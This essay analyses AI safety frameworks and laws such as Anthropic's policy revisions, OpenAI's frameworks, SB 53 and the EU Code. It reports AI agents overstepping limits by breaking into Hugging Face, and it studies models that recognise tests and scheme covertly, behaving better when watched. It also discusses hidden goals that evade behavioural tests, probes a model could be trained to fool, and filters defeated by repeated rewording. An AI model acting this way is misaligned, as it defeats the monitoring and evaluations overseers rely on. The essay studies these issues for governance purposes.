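Anthropic's original policy required protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) once a model might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These include classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Karnofsky writes that researchers prioritized these classifiers largely because the policy required models to resist "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around safeguards.

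Building the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap, and update them as the products changed. Other teams had to make sure partner companies selling access to the models used the same protections. The people involved had different managers and priorities, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a goal that the leadership had publicly endorsed, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy.

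There is also some evidence about staffing. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and reports that it led the company to build up its security team more aggressively. The company also put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data can leave its network, which makes it harder to steal the very large file that holds a model's weights. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected the many small improvements that protect against ordinary attacks.

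To activate ASL-3, Anthropic prepared a report for its board and the public on why its safeguards were adequate. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that collecting the information in one place showed the company where its defenses were weakest. Later, when someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Planning and publication both contributed to this effect, since an explanation that nobody outside the company would read might not have deterred anyone.

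Karnofsky is not a neutral source, having helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. But the essay also admits failures that someone who wanted only to promote the policy would probably have left out. Karnofsky is unsure whether jailbreak resistance was worth all the effort, and doesn't think the policy made staff sacrifice every other objective for safety.

The safeguards came before the law, so the law can't explain the change, and no particular accident seems to have prompted it. Test results are a more serious alternative explanation. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. Perhaps any company would have reacted to such results. But most of these companies had frameworks that called for the tests and set out how to respond to a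 worrying result, so these may have shaped their reactions as well.

The same policy worked badly when it demanded too much. At the next levels of capability, it was widely understood to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this within two years without pausing development or something close to it. Staff lost the urgency they had felt about ASL-3. They also came under what he calls "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not reached those levels, because the opposite conclusion could have stopped the company's work. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

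That fits the record of the factories that cut pollution after states made them write plans. They also seem to have made the improvements they could afford. If AI developers behave the same way, planning will do least to get the most expensive safeguards adopted, including some that protect against the gravest dangers.

It's also doubtful that a legally required plan will have the same effect as one a company chose to adopt. Anthropic's policy had influential supporters inside the company, and Karnofsky acknowledges that such policies depend mostly on having staff who take them seriously. The leading developers already had plans. When Anthropic published its framework for SB 53, it described much of the content as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) was able to match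 measures in the European Code to things companies were already doing. Companies with fewer practices in place may have gained more, but their insiders have not published accounts as detailed as Karnofsky's.

### Better documents, and missing ones

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows what the laws can add. It serves as the company's safety framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements" and kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the new document applies relevant parts of that framework to specific legal duties.

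The EU Code requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation, such as the use of AI to interfere in elections. OpenAI removed persuasion from the main risks in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. A year later, the legal document listed manipulation, which was not in the older framework, as one of four risk categories. This is good evidence that the mandate caused the change, since the company had dropped a similar subject when it was free to choose.

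But as far as the framework shows, OpenAI changed little beyond the text. It defines three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring people's use of a model after release works better against influence campaigns than testing the model beforehand. That may be right, but so far OpenAI has responded to the Code with a heading and an explanation, and no threshold that would make it do anything differently. OpenAI's *Advancing Responsible AI Across Europe* likewise supports the company's case for responsible development mostly with practices that predate the European rules, such as testing by outside experts and publishing system cards.

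Developers can also carry on despite pressure. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, then published one about three weeks later, after criticism. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model, and did not produce one when safety researchers objected. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Competition to release quickly is the obvious explanation for all three, though the companies did not give it as their reason.

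These were all voluntary commitments. Under SB 53, a gap like Google's could now lead to a penalty, and OpenAI could no longer rely on its own view of what counts as a frontier model. The act should therefore modestly change practice by making missing reports rarer, but it will do less about short, uninformative ones.

It can be hard to tell whether a company is ignoring a rule or has concluded that the rule doesn't apply. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a newly discovered incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The AI Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so OpenAI may have defied the law or read it in a defensible way.

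Developers seem to respond faster to accidents than to criticism of their documents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down the test and strengthened its safeguards within weeks. By September it was asking Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that models must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The break-in is a likely reason for the timing, but OpenAI was also facing an investigation in California, and national rules might replace differing state laws. The request also doesn't oblige OpenAI to do anything unless Congress acts.

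### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic had loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy before. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On May 14, eight days before releasing its first model under ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that the relevant dangers did not depend much on theft. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite of the policy.

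| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with unacceptable risk | Anthropic would not train or deploy them without adequate safeguards | No general promise to hold back |
| Security against state-backed hackers | Required for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI able to do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic would explain in writing how it had made the risk acceptable | Threshold removed |
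| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a public list of safety goals |

The earlier promise to hold back always had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover any competitor about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts with weaker commitments and adds stronger ones if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

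Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a model that could greatly accelerate research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation has arisen. Because these conditions are so hard to verify, the promise is unlikely to delay many models.

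Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the world could end up more dangerous than if nobody had paused. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

Anthropic adds that the thresholds were much harder to apply than it expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't enough to show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous evidence persuades few people. It also blames a political climate hostile to regulation, and cites a RAND report that found the strongest level of security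 for model weights to be "currently not possible".

Many critics accept that Anthropic's old policy was unworkable, but object that the company benefited from a promise and then withdrew it. Mowshowitz recalls that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once told a skeptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that only someone who hadn't read the policy could miss them. Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, also took the policy to mean that Anthropic would stop building models it could not control. But in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, commenters disagreed about whether earlier descriptions of such commitments had implied that a company would pause even if others did not.

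Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly before it had to break the promise, but argues that the company must still lose some trust and that the change makes future agreements between companies harder. GovAI worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding the new reports. It also asks why Anthropic, which blames a collective action problem, isn't campaigning harder for regulation, the usual remedy. On balance, GovAI prefers an honest weaker policy to a stronger one that Anthropic would not have followed.

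Karnofsky replies to the first complaint that no frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy, so the public lost little when Anthropic admitted it. That may well be true, but it supports the critics as much as the company. If the promise was never likely to stop anything, it was worth little to the employees and outsiders who relied on it.

By the company's own account, competition explains most of the change. Karnofsky says the main purpose was to fix flaws in the policy's design, but the most serious flaw was the disadvantage of acting alone, which results from competition. SB 53 can't have started the rewrite, because Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, seven months before California enacted the law.

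Fear of SB 53's penalties doesn't explain the change either, because Anthropic had already put its legal commitments in another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it released on December 19, 2025. Anthropic was the first major company to publish a plan for complying with the act, according to *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025).

In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures companies can't abandon their safety practices "quietly later once models get more capable". Two months later it openly abandoned its most ambitious promise, which was in its voluntary policy, a document SB 53 doesn't cover. But the law did keep cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons in Anthropic's public commitments. The compliance framework covers them because SB 53 names them, while version 3.0 of the voluntary policy leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons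 and no longer mentions cyber operations.

Using two documents makes it harder to hold the company to account, but companies would probably delete the aspirations in their voluntary policies if each one could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic has continued to revise its voluntary policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

### Why it can pay to promise less

Karnofsky reports expecting people to treat the original policy as a first draft, and says that someone who foresaw the anger over later changes would have designed a far less ambitious policy. This is a general problem with holding companies to their word, because a company that is punished only for breaking promises is safest making ones that nobody can prove it has broken.

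Suppose a developer can promise either a four-week test by outside experts before every release or testing "as appropriate". With either wording, it would run the full test before most launches. But one launch in five is so urgent that a four-week delay would cost $50 million. If the developer skips a test it specifically promised, there is a 50 percent chance that someone finds out, in which case the fine, legal fees and bad publicity cost it $10 million.

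On an urgent launch, breaking the precise promise costs the developer an average of 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million. Delaying the launch would cost much more, so the developer skips the test. Averaged over all its launches, the precise wording costs 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million per launch. The vague wording costs nothing and results in the same testing.

A tougher penalty makes a developer keep a precise promise, but it also gives a developer that can choose its own wording even more reason to be vague. If getting caught costs $200 million, breaking the promise costs $100 million on average, so a developer that has made a precise promise will accept the $50 million delay. The promise then costs 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million per launch, ten times as much as before.

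| Situation (invented figures) | Average cost per launch of a precise promise | Average cost per launch of a vague promise | Cheaper wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting caught costs $10 million | $1 million; skips the test when rushed | $0; skips the test when rushed | Vague |
| Getting caught costs $200 million | $10 million; always tests | $0; skips the test when rushed | Vague |
| Getting caught costs $200 million, and vague wording itself costs $12 million per launch | $10 million; always tests | $12 million; skips the test when rushed | Precise |

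So penalties for broken promises need to be paired with something that discourages vague ones. The high share of weakened commitments in recent framework revisions is consistent with an incentive to be vague, though companies may have weakened them for other reasons. OpenAI's legal framework, published three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, could be an example. OpenAI promises to tailor its safety measures to a model's capabilities "as appropriate", but doesn't list the safeguards that each tier requires. It also says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the company decides what is acceptable. There is no evidence that the dispute influenced the wording, and OpenAI needed a document for the EU Code anyway. Still, a prosecutor would find it harder to prove a breach of this text than of the Preparedness Framework.

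Minimum content rules are the most direct way to discourage vagueness. SB 53 requires developers to address ten subjects, and a court might decide that a paragraph with no substance doesn't address its subject, but the act's wording still leaves room for generalities. The EU Code is somewhat stricter about process. Under the measures quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories must base decisions to develop or release a model on whether its risks are acceptable, and must assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organization. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" may also help, if the state enforces it.

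Comparison with rivals can have a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute compared five developers' frameworks with the Code's measures, which makes gaps in any one company's framework easy to see. It listed no framework for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Such a comparison hurts a company only if a customer, employee or official acts on it, and it can backfire if readers punish the company that promises most when it later falls short. Other developers may have learned this from the reaction to version 3.0.

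Karnofsky now puts more hope in comparing companies' reports than in comparing their promises. If Anthropic publishes a detailed Risk Report and a rival publishes a thin one, the rival may feel pressure to improve, even if both have equally flexible policies. SB 53's transparency reports could support the same comparison. Describing a test that has already been run doesn't commit a developer to anything in the future, so the developer has less reason to be vague, unless the results are bad.

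## If developers follow their frameworks, does risk fall?

Following a safety framework can lower risk, but nobody can yet say by how much. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability much more reliably than they can show that it lacks one or will behave well in use. Estimates of the harm a model could do depend heavily on expert judgment. One company's safeguards against misuse may protect the public for only a few months before someone else releases a similar model without them.

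### Four steps, and what each one assumes

A framework that covers cyberattacks might require the developer to add a filter for harmful requests before releasing any model that could help an amateur break into well-defended systems. The developer sets this threshold, tests the model against it, adds the filter if the model crosses it, and then decides whether to release it. The developer could do all of this faithfully and still fail to prevent an attack.

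The threshold has to pick out the models that are dangerous. If it covers only what one copy of a model can do, it will miss dangers that arise when many copies work together. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and testing one agent alone would have revealed little about what the group could do.

The test has to bring out the model's full ability. Attackers may spend months finding better instructions and tools for a model, while the developer's testers may have a few weeks. If the testers stop too early, they will rate the model below a capability threshold that a patient attacker could get it to reach.

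The safeguard has to withstand people who keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of harmful requests, and an attacker rewords the same request 100 times. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63.

If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 10 percent, at least until the attacker opens another account. So a framework that requires only a filter protects much less than one that also requires the developer to watch for repeated attempts.

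A developer that applies its safeguards only at release can reduce dangers that arise afterward, as misuse by customers usually does. But it does nothing about the risks of internal deployment or about accidents during testing, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### What can a test show?

If a model does something dangerous in a test, the developer knows that it can. A test in which nothing goes wrong is weaker evidence about what the model can do. After 300 clean runs, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the model acts dangerously in less than about 1 percent of runs (3 ÷ 300). A rate of 1 percent would mean 10,000 dangerous actions in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean runs, and the result would still hold only if the model behaved the same way in use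 as in the tests.

Behavioral tests may be unable to verify some properties, however many times they are run. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a model that hides a goal during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had the goal. They accept that behavioral tests can show that a model has a capability, or measure a well-defined property such as bias, but object to using them as proof that a model has no hidden objectives or doesn't deceive people.

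Seth and Sankarapu rated 21 laws and other governance documents by whether outside evaluators could check the claims involved with the access they normally get. SB 53 received the lowest rating, because checking claims about catastrophic capabilities would take evidence from inside the model. The rating is somewhat harsh, since SB 53 requires developers to assess and describe their risks, not to prove that a model has no hidden goals. But Seth and Sankarapu separate what a law requires from what anyone can verify, so their warning still holds. A developer can comply fully and still have no good evidence that its model has no hidden goals.

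Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from a model's internal activity. One tool is a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that uses this activity to estimate whether the model is being deceptive. In an experiment they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, the probes would flag about ten honest answers for each deceptive one. Seth and Sankarapu concede that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe, and that these methods aren't mature enough to close the gap.

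### Models that recognize tests

Models can often tell a test from real use, so the worry about hidden behavior is not merely theoretical. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions designed to reveal whether the models could tell them apart. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. All of these models now have successors.

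A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared two versions of Claude. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. But the share of tests in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. A developer that only searched the models' written reasoning for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

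A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for safety if it changes what the model does. The best evidence that it does comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that covert misbehavior increased when the experimenters suppressed models' reasoning about their situation and decreased when they added reasoning about being in a test. Training the models not to scheme also made them more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have been better behavior under observation.

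Other results are less clear. *SayDo* (November 2026), a study of AI models controlling simulated robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But the models may have become suspicious mainly when the danger was obvious, and obvious dangers are easier to avoid. The researchers found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In one episode, a model suspected a test and considered that it might be right to refuse, but guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a substance, and poured it.

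Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behavior under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions like ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and a developer has set a limit of 10 percent. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is

5 − (−20) = 25 percent,

so the model breaks the limit while appearing to meet it. Mixing the two kinds of conditions and averaging the results doesn't solve the problem. A model that always behaves well in tests and never in use gets the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both. The developer has to report the two rates separately, and for many dangerous tasks it has no ordinary use to compare with.

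### How much testing can still do

The strongest reply is that a developer needn't prove a model has no hidden goals if its safeguards would work even if the model had them. In this approach, called AI control, the developer assumes the model may be hostile, restricts and monitors it, and has testers try to defeat the restrictions, for example by instructing the model to break them. Such a test doesn't depend on the model revealing its real intentions. Seth and Sankarapu answer that control limits risk only while the restrictions hold. OpenAI's restrictions failed in July, but investigators could at least find the gaps afterward, which they couldn't do with a goal that a model successfully hides.

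*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that test results can still be informative when a model suspects it is being tested, because many dangerous tasks would look suspicious in real use too. If a model asked to run a power grid suspects a test both in the laboratory and on a real grid, its behavior in the laboratory is still a fair guide. This holds only if the tasks in testing and in use are alike. The argument doesn't cover suspicion caused by the test environment, such as invented company names or empty file histories, though developers can reduce this by making their tests more realistic.

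Following a framework probably does more to reduce misuse than to prevent a model from deliberately evading control, unless the framework also requires strong containment. To reduce misuse, a developer mostly needs to know what its model can do and whether its filters work, and skilled testers can learn a lot about both. To prevent loss of control, the developer also needs to know what the model would do when unobserved, which is hard to learn from tests.

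### Why a threshold can't show how much risk fell

A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to act without knowing how much harm it is preventing. To estimate the harm prevented in a year, it would have to multiply four quantities:

attempted attacks × increase in the chance of success × harm per success × share of the increase that safeguards prevent.

Suppose two models cross the same biological-weapons threshold. For each, 20 groups a year attempt an attack, a successful attack kills 1,000 people, and safeguards prevent three quarters of the added danger. One model would raise a group's chance of success from 1 to 1.1 percent, and the other from 1 to 3 percent. All of these figures are invented. The expected number of deaths prevented each year is

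20 × 0.001 × 1,000 × 0.75 = 15 for the first model, and

20 × 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.75 = 300 for the second.

Both developers could publish the same report, stating that the model crossed the threshold and that they applied the required safeguards. The report would not show that one set of safeguards was 20 times as effective as the other, or whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

Researchers are trying to fill this gap, but their methods are at an early stage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts and compares two proposals. In the scenario approach, analysts break an attack into steps, estimate the chance of success at each step with and without AI, and simulate the results many times to get a range of likely damage. The other approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how each factor changes the probability of others,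 to estimate the chance that harm will exceed a chosen limit. Researchers behind both approaches helped write the paper, but they are frank about the problems.

Analysts can model only some of the possible attacks, so their estimate of the total risk is likely to be too low. An underestimate can still help a developer choose between two safeguards, but it can't show that an AI model is safe. Most current risk models also treat the steps of an attack as independent. Suppose experts think an AI model has a 50 percent chance of being good enough at each of five steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that it can manage all five is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If a model that is good at one step is always good at the rest, the chance is 50 percent. Jackson and colleagues expect the capabilities of language models to be highly correlated, so estimates that assume independence could miss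 much of the risk.

The inputs are uncertain too. Benchmarks measure how well a model does on set tasks, and experts have to guess what a score means for a real attack. Few experts know both AI and the relevant weapons well, and some researchers have begun using language models as simulated experts. This is circular, because estimates of the dangers of language models would then depend partly on language models.

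The hardest problem is checking the risk estimates. Insurers can compare a flood model with decades of floods, but there has been no AI catastrophe to compare these estimates with. Analysts can check whether small changes in the assumptions overturn the result, or whether several different risk models rank the same safeguard as most helpful. Matching rankings are useful even if the models produce different estimates of the number of deaths, but they could also result from a mistake common to all the models.

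The EU Code requires signatories to use "state of the art" risk modeling but doesn't define it, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what the state of the art is. A signatory can therefore comply by producing a careful estimate that could be wrong by a large factor. Producing the estimate is still worthwhile, because the developer has to write down its assumptions and can see where it most needs evidence, but a regulator can't use the result to determine how much safer the public is.

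### Models outside the rules

Safeguards on one company's model prevent less harm if an attacker can use another company's model instead. SB 53's framework and reporting rules apply only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and only those above a revenue threshold must publish a framework. As training methods improve, models below a fixed computing threshold also become more capable. If developers could reach the same capability with a third of the computation each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in one year would need about 3 × 10^25 the next, and its developer could fall outside the law without intending to.

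Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to control. A user can run one privately, where the developer can't monitor requests or close an account, and can often train it not to refuse. Many of the best come from Chinese companies, and a California court would have trouble enforcing a penalty against them.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months. The gap for biological weapons could be different.

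When open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, safeguards on closed models mainly delay misuse. Suppose attackers would misuse a new capability at a constant rate for two years, and that safeguards stop them completely until an open-weight model has the same capability. A three-month gap then prevents about 13 percent (3 ÷ 24) of the misuse, and a seven-month gap prevents about 29 percent. The delay may reduce harm by more than these percentages, because the early months are probably the most dangerous. Software companies can use the time to fix flaws before attackers find them. Defenses against biological weapons take much longer to build, so a delay of a few months helps less.

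Safeguards against accidental loss of control keep more of their value when some developers are outside the rules. If OpenAI contains its own agents, it prevents the break-ins they would have caused, whatever other developers do. But these safeguards do nothing about the other developers' agents.

### False reassurance

Disclosure could also make people less careful. A developer can truthfully tell customers that it complies with SB 53, but the act sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Customers who take compliance as a sign of safety may give AI agents access to more of their systems. If a developer's safeguards halve the risk from each dangerous task, but reassured customers hand over three times as many, the total risk is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was. In this example, the safeguards reduce total risk only if the number of dangerous tasks less than doubles.

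No study appears to have measured this effect for AI safety frameworks. The effect may be small among the general public, since few customers are likely to read the frameworks. Officials and large companies, whose decisions affect many people, are more likely to rely on them. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that misleading test results can influence regulatory approval, purchasing and public trust.

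A developer can reduce the danger by describing its evidence more precisely. Instead of calling a model safe, it could report that the model did not attempt sabotage in 300 simulated office tasks, but showed signs of recognizing the test in a quarter of them. Seth and Sankarapu want laws to similarly distinguish claims that tests can support from claims they can't. Developers may resist because the more precise statement is less useful for advertising.

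### Could disclosure speed up a race?

Another possible harm comes from what rivals learn. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, it succeeds with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster with probability 0.2.

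If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means ability matters more than cutting corners.

The teams' choices depend on what they know. In a race between two teams, a team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses safety of x ÷ (1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses safety equal to its lead divided by e, again up to 1. When e = 1, a leader that is ahead by only 0.2 chooses safety of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to this two-team race.

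| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues' best-known conclusion, that more information increases the danger, holds only in part. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, are always the safest. Real companies know something about their own models, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Publishing capabilities raises the risk when ability matters a lot, because close races are then more common than races between two weak teams. It lowers the risk when ability matters less and the rivals don't much mind losing.

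The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption in a model of two states developing a dangerous military technology. They add a measure of decisiveness, m, so that a state with a lead of d wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−md)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and a 95 percent chance if m is 6. When luck matters more, cutting corners gains a state less, and publishing capabilities tends to be safer than keeping them private. In the main simulation, publication becomes the riskier option only when m is above 6.

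In this model, publication leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the corner-cutting with the space race after Sputnik. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States wrongly believed it was far behind and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they were chosen as illustrations and don't test the model.

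People may give up less readily than they do in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The experiment was a simplified game, and executives might behave differently, but a company that learned from a rival's report that it was behind might well do the same.

In both race models, each competitor chooses its safety level only once. Real companies can watch each other and respond, so information can help in a way the models leave out. In 2026 the heads of several leading developers said they would favor slowing down, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms could do so without government intervention. Each firm holds back as long as the other does. If a firm's internal models stay hidden, it can break the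 arrangement and build a lead before its rival notices. Suppose both firms have agreed to match the pace of safety research, which is 40 percent of the fastest possible pace of AI development. A firm that secretly goes at full speed for six months gains a lead of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 months of full-speed work.

Whether earlier disclosure helps depends on how likely a disaster is. If it is unlikely enough, the firms race even when they can see everything. If it is likely enough, they can hold back even if they are slow to learn about each other. In between, they can hold back only if the delay is short, and even then they may race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can't restart. It finds that if the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each would rather wait to see the other stop. Still faster detection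 can make stopping worthwhile again.

SB 53 and the EU Code probably do little to speed up or slow a race between developers. Under SB 53, developers publish their test results when they release a model, at which point rivals can buy access and test it themselves. The summaries of internal use go only to Cal OES. Publishing the capabilities of internal models would matter more, and the effect would depend partly on what companies had already promised. For example, Anthropic's promise to delay some models depends partly on whether it has a clear lead. With better information about competitors, Anthropic could learn that it had one, or that a competitor was close behind.

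## Do disclosure laws lead to better laws?

California has moved toward stronger AI laws since it passed SB 53, but developers' disclosures under the act seem to have contributed little. When the state recommended mandatory safety standards in November 2026, neither of the yearly reports meant to give legislators evidence from SB 53 had come out. The break-in at Hugging Face, which officials say SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report, probably did much more to change minds. SB 53 may still have helped by giving critics a specific text to amend.

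### The case for starting with disclosure

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that a disclosure law eases the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early on thin evidence and acting too late. A legislature can pass a disclosure law before it chooses the final rules, then use the evidence companies have to produce to choose them. A California State Assembly committee analysis quoted a warning about the dilemma in July 2025, so legislators knew of it when they considered SB 53.

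The argument assumes that legislators learn something new from disclosures, and soon enough to use it. SB 53 is slow by this standard. Developers' duties began in January 2026, but the state's yearly review of which models and companies the act should cover starts only in 2027 (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). The first summary of incidents from Cal OES is due the same year. A California law usually takes effect the January after it passes, unless two thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent or the state finds another shortcut (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If legislators wait for the 2027 reports and then pass an ordinary bill, the new rules will apply from January 2028. By then, developers will probably have replaced the models described in the first disclosures several times.

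### From the 2024 veto to the 2026 recommendations

California did not wait for those reports. The table shows how its policy changed.

| Date | Event | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Never became law |
| June 2025 | Newsom's expert group publishes its report | Advice |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | None |
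| August 21, 2026 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | Request |
| August 30, 2026 | The Assembly passes SB 813; Newsom later signs it | Law |
| By November 2026 | Newsom signs AB 1405 | Law; registry starts in 2029 |
| September 18, 2026 | Newsom orders agencies to recommend stronger rules | Executive order |
| November 18, 2026 | The state recommends mandatory standards | Proposal |

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* went well beyond disclosure. It would have banned the release of a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable critical harm, and it would have required developers to get an independent audit every year from January 2026. Critics objected to the bill's new liability for harm, its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and its identity checks on cloud-computing customers. Pho (2026), in *California’s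 first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recalls that eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate, an unusual step for a state bill.

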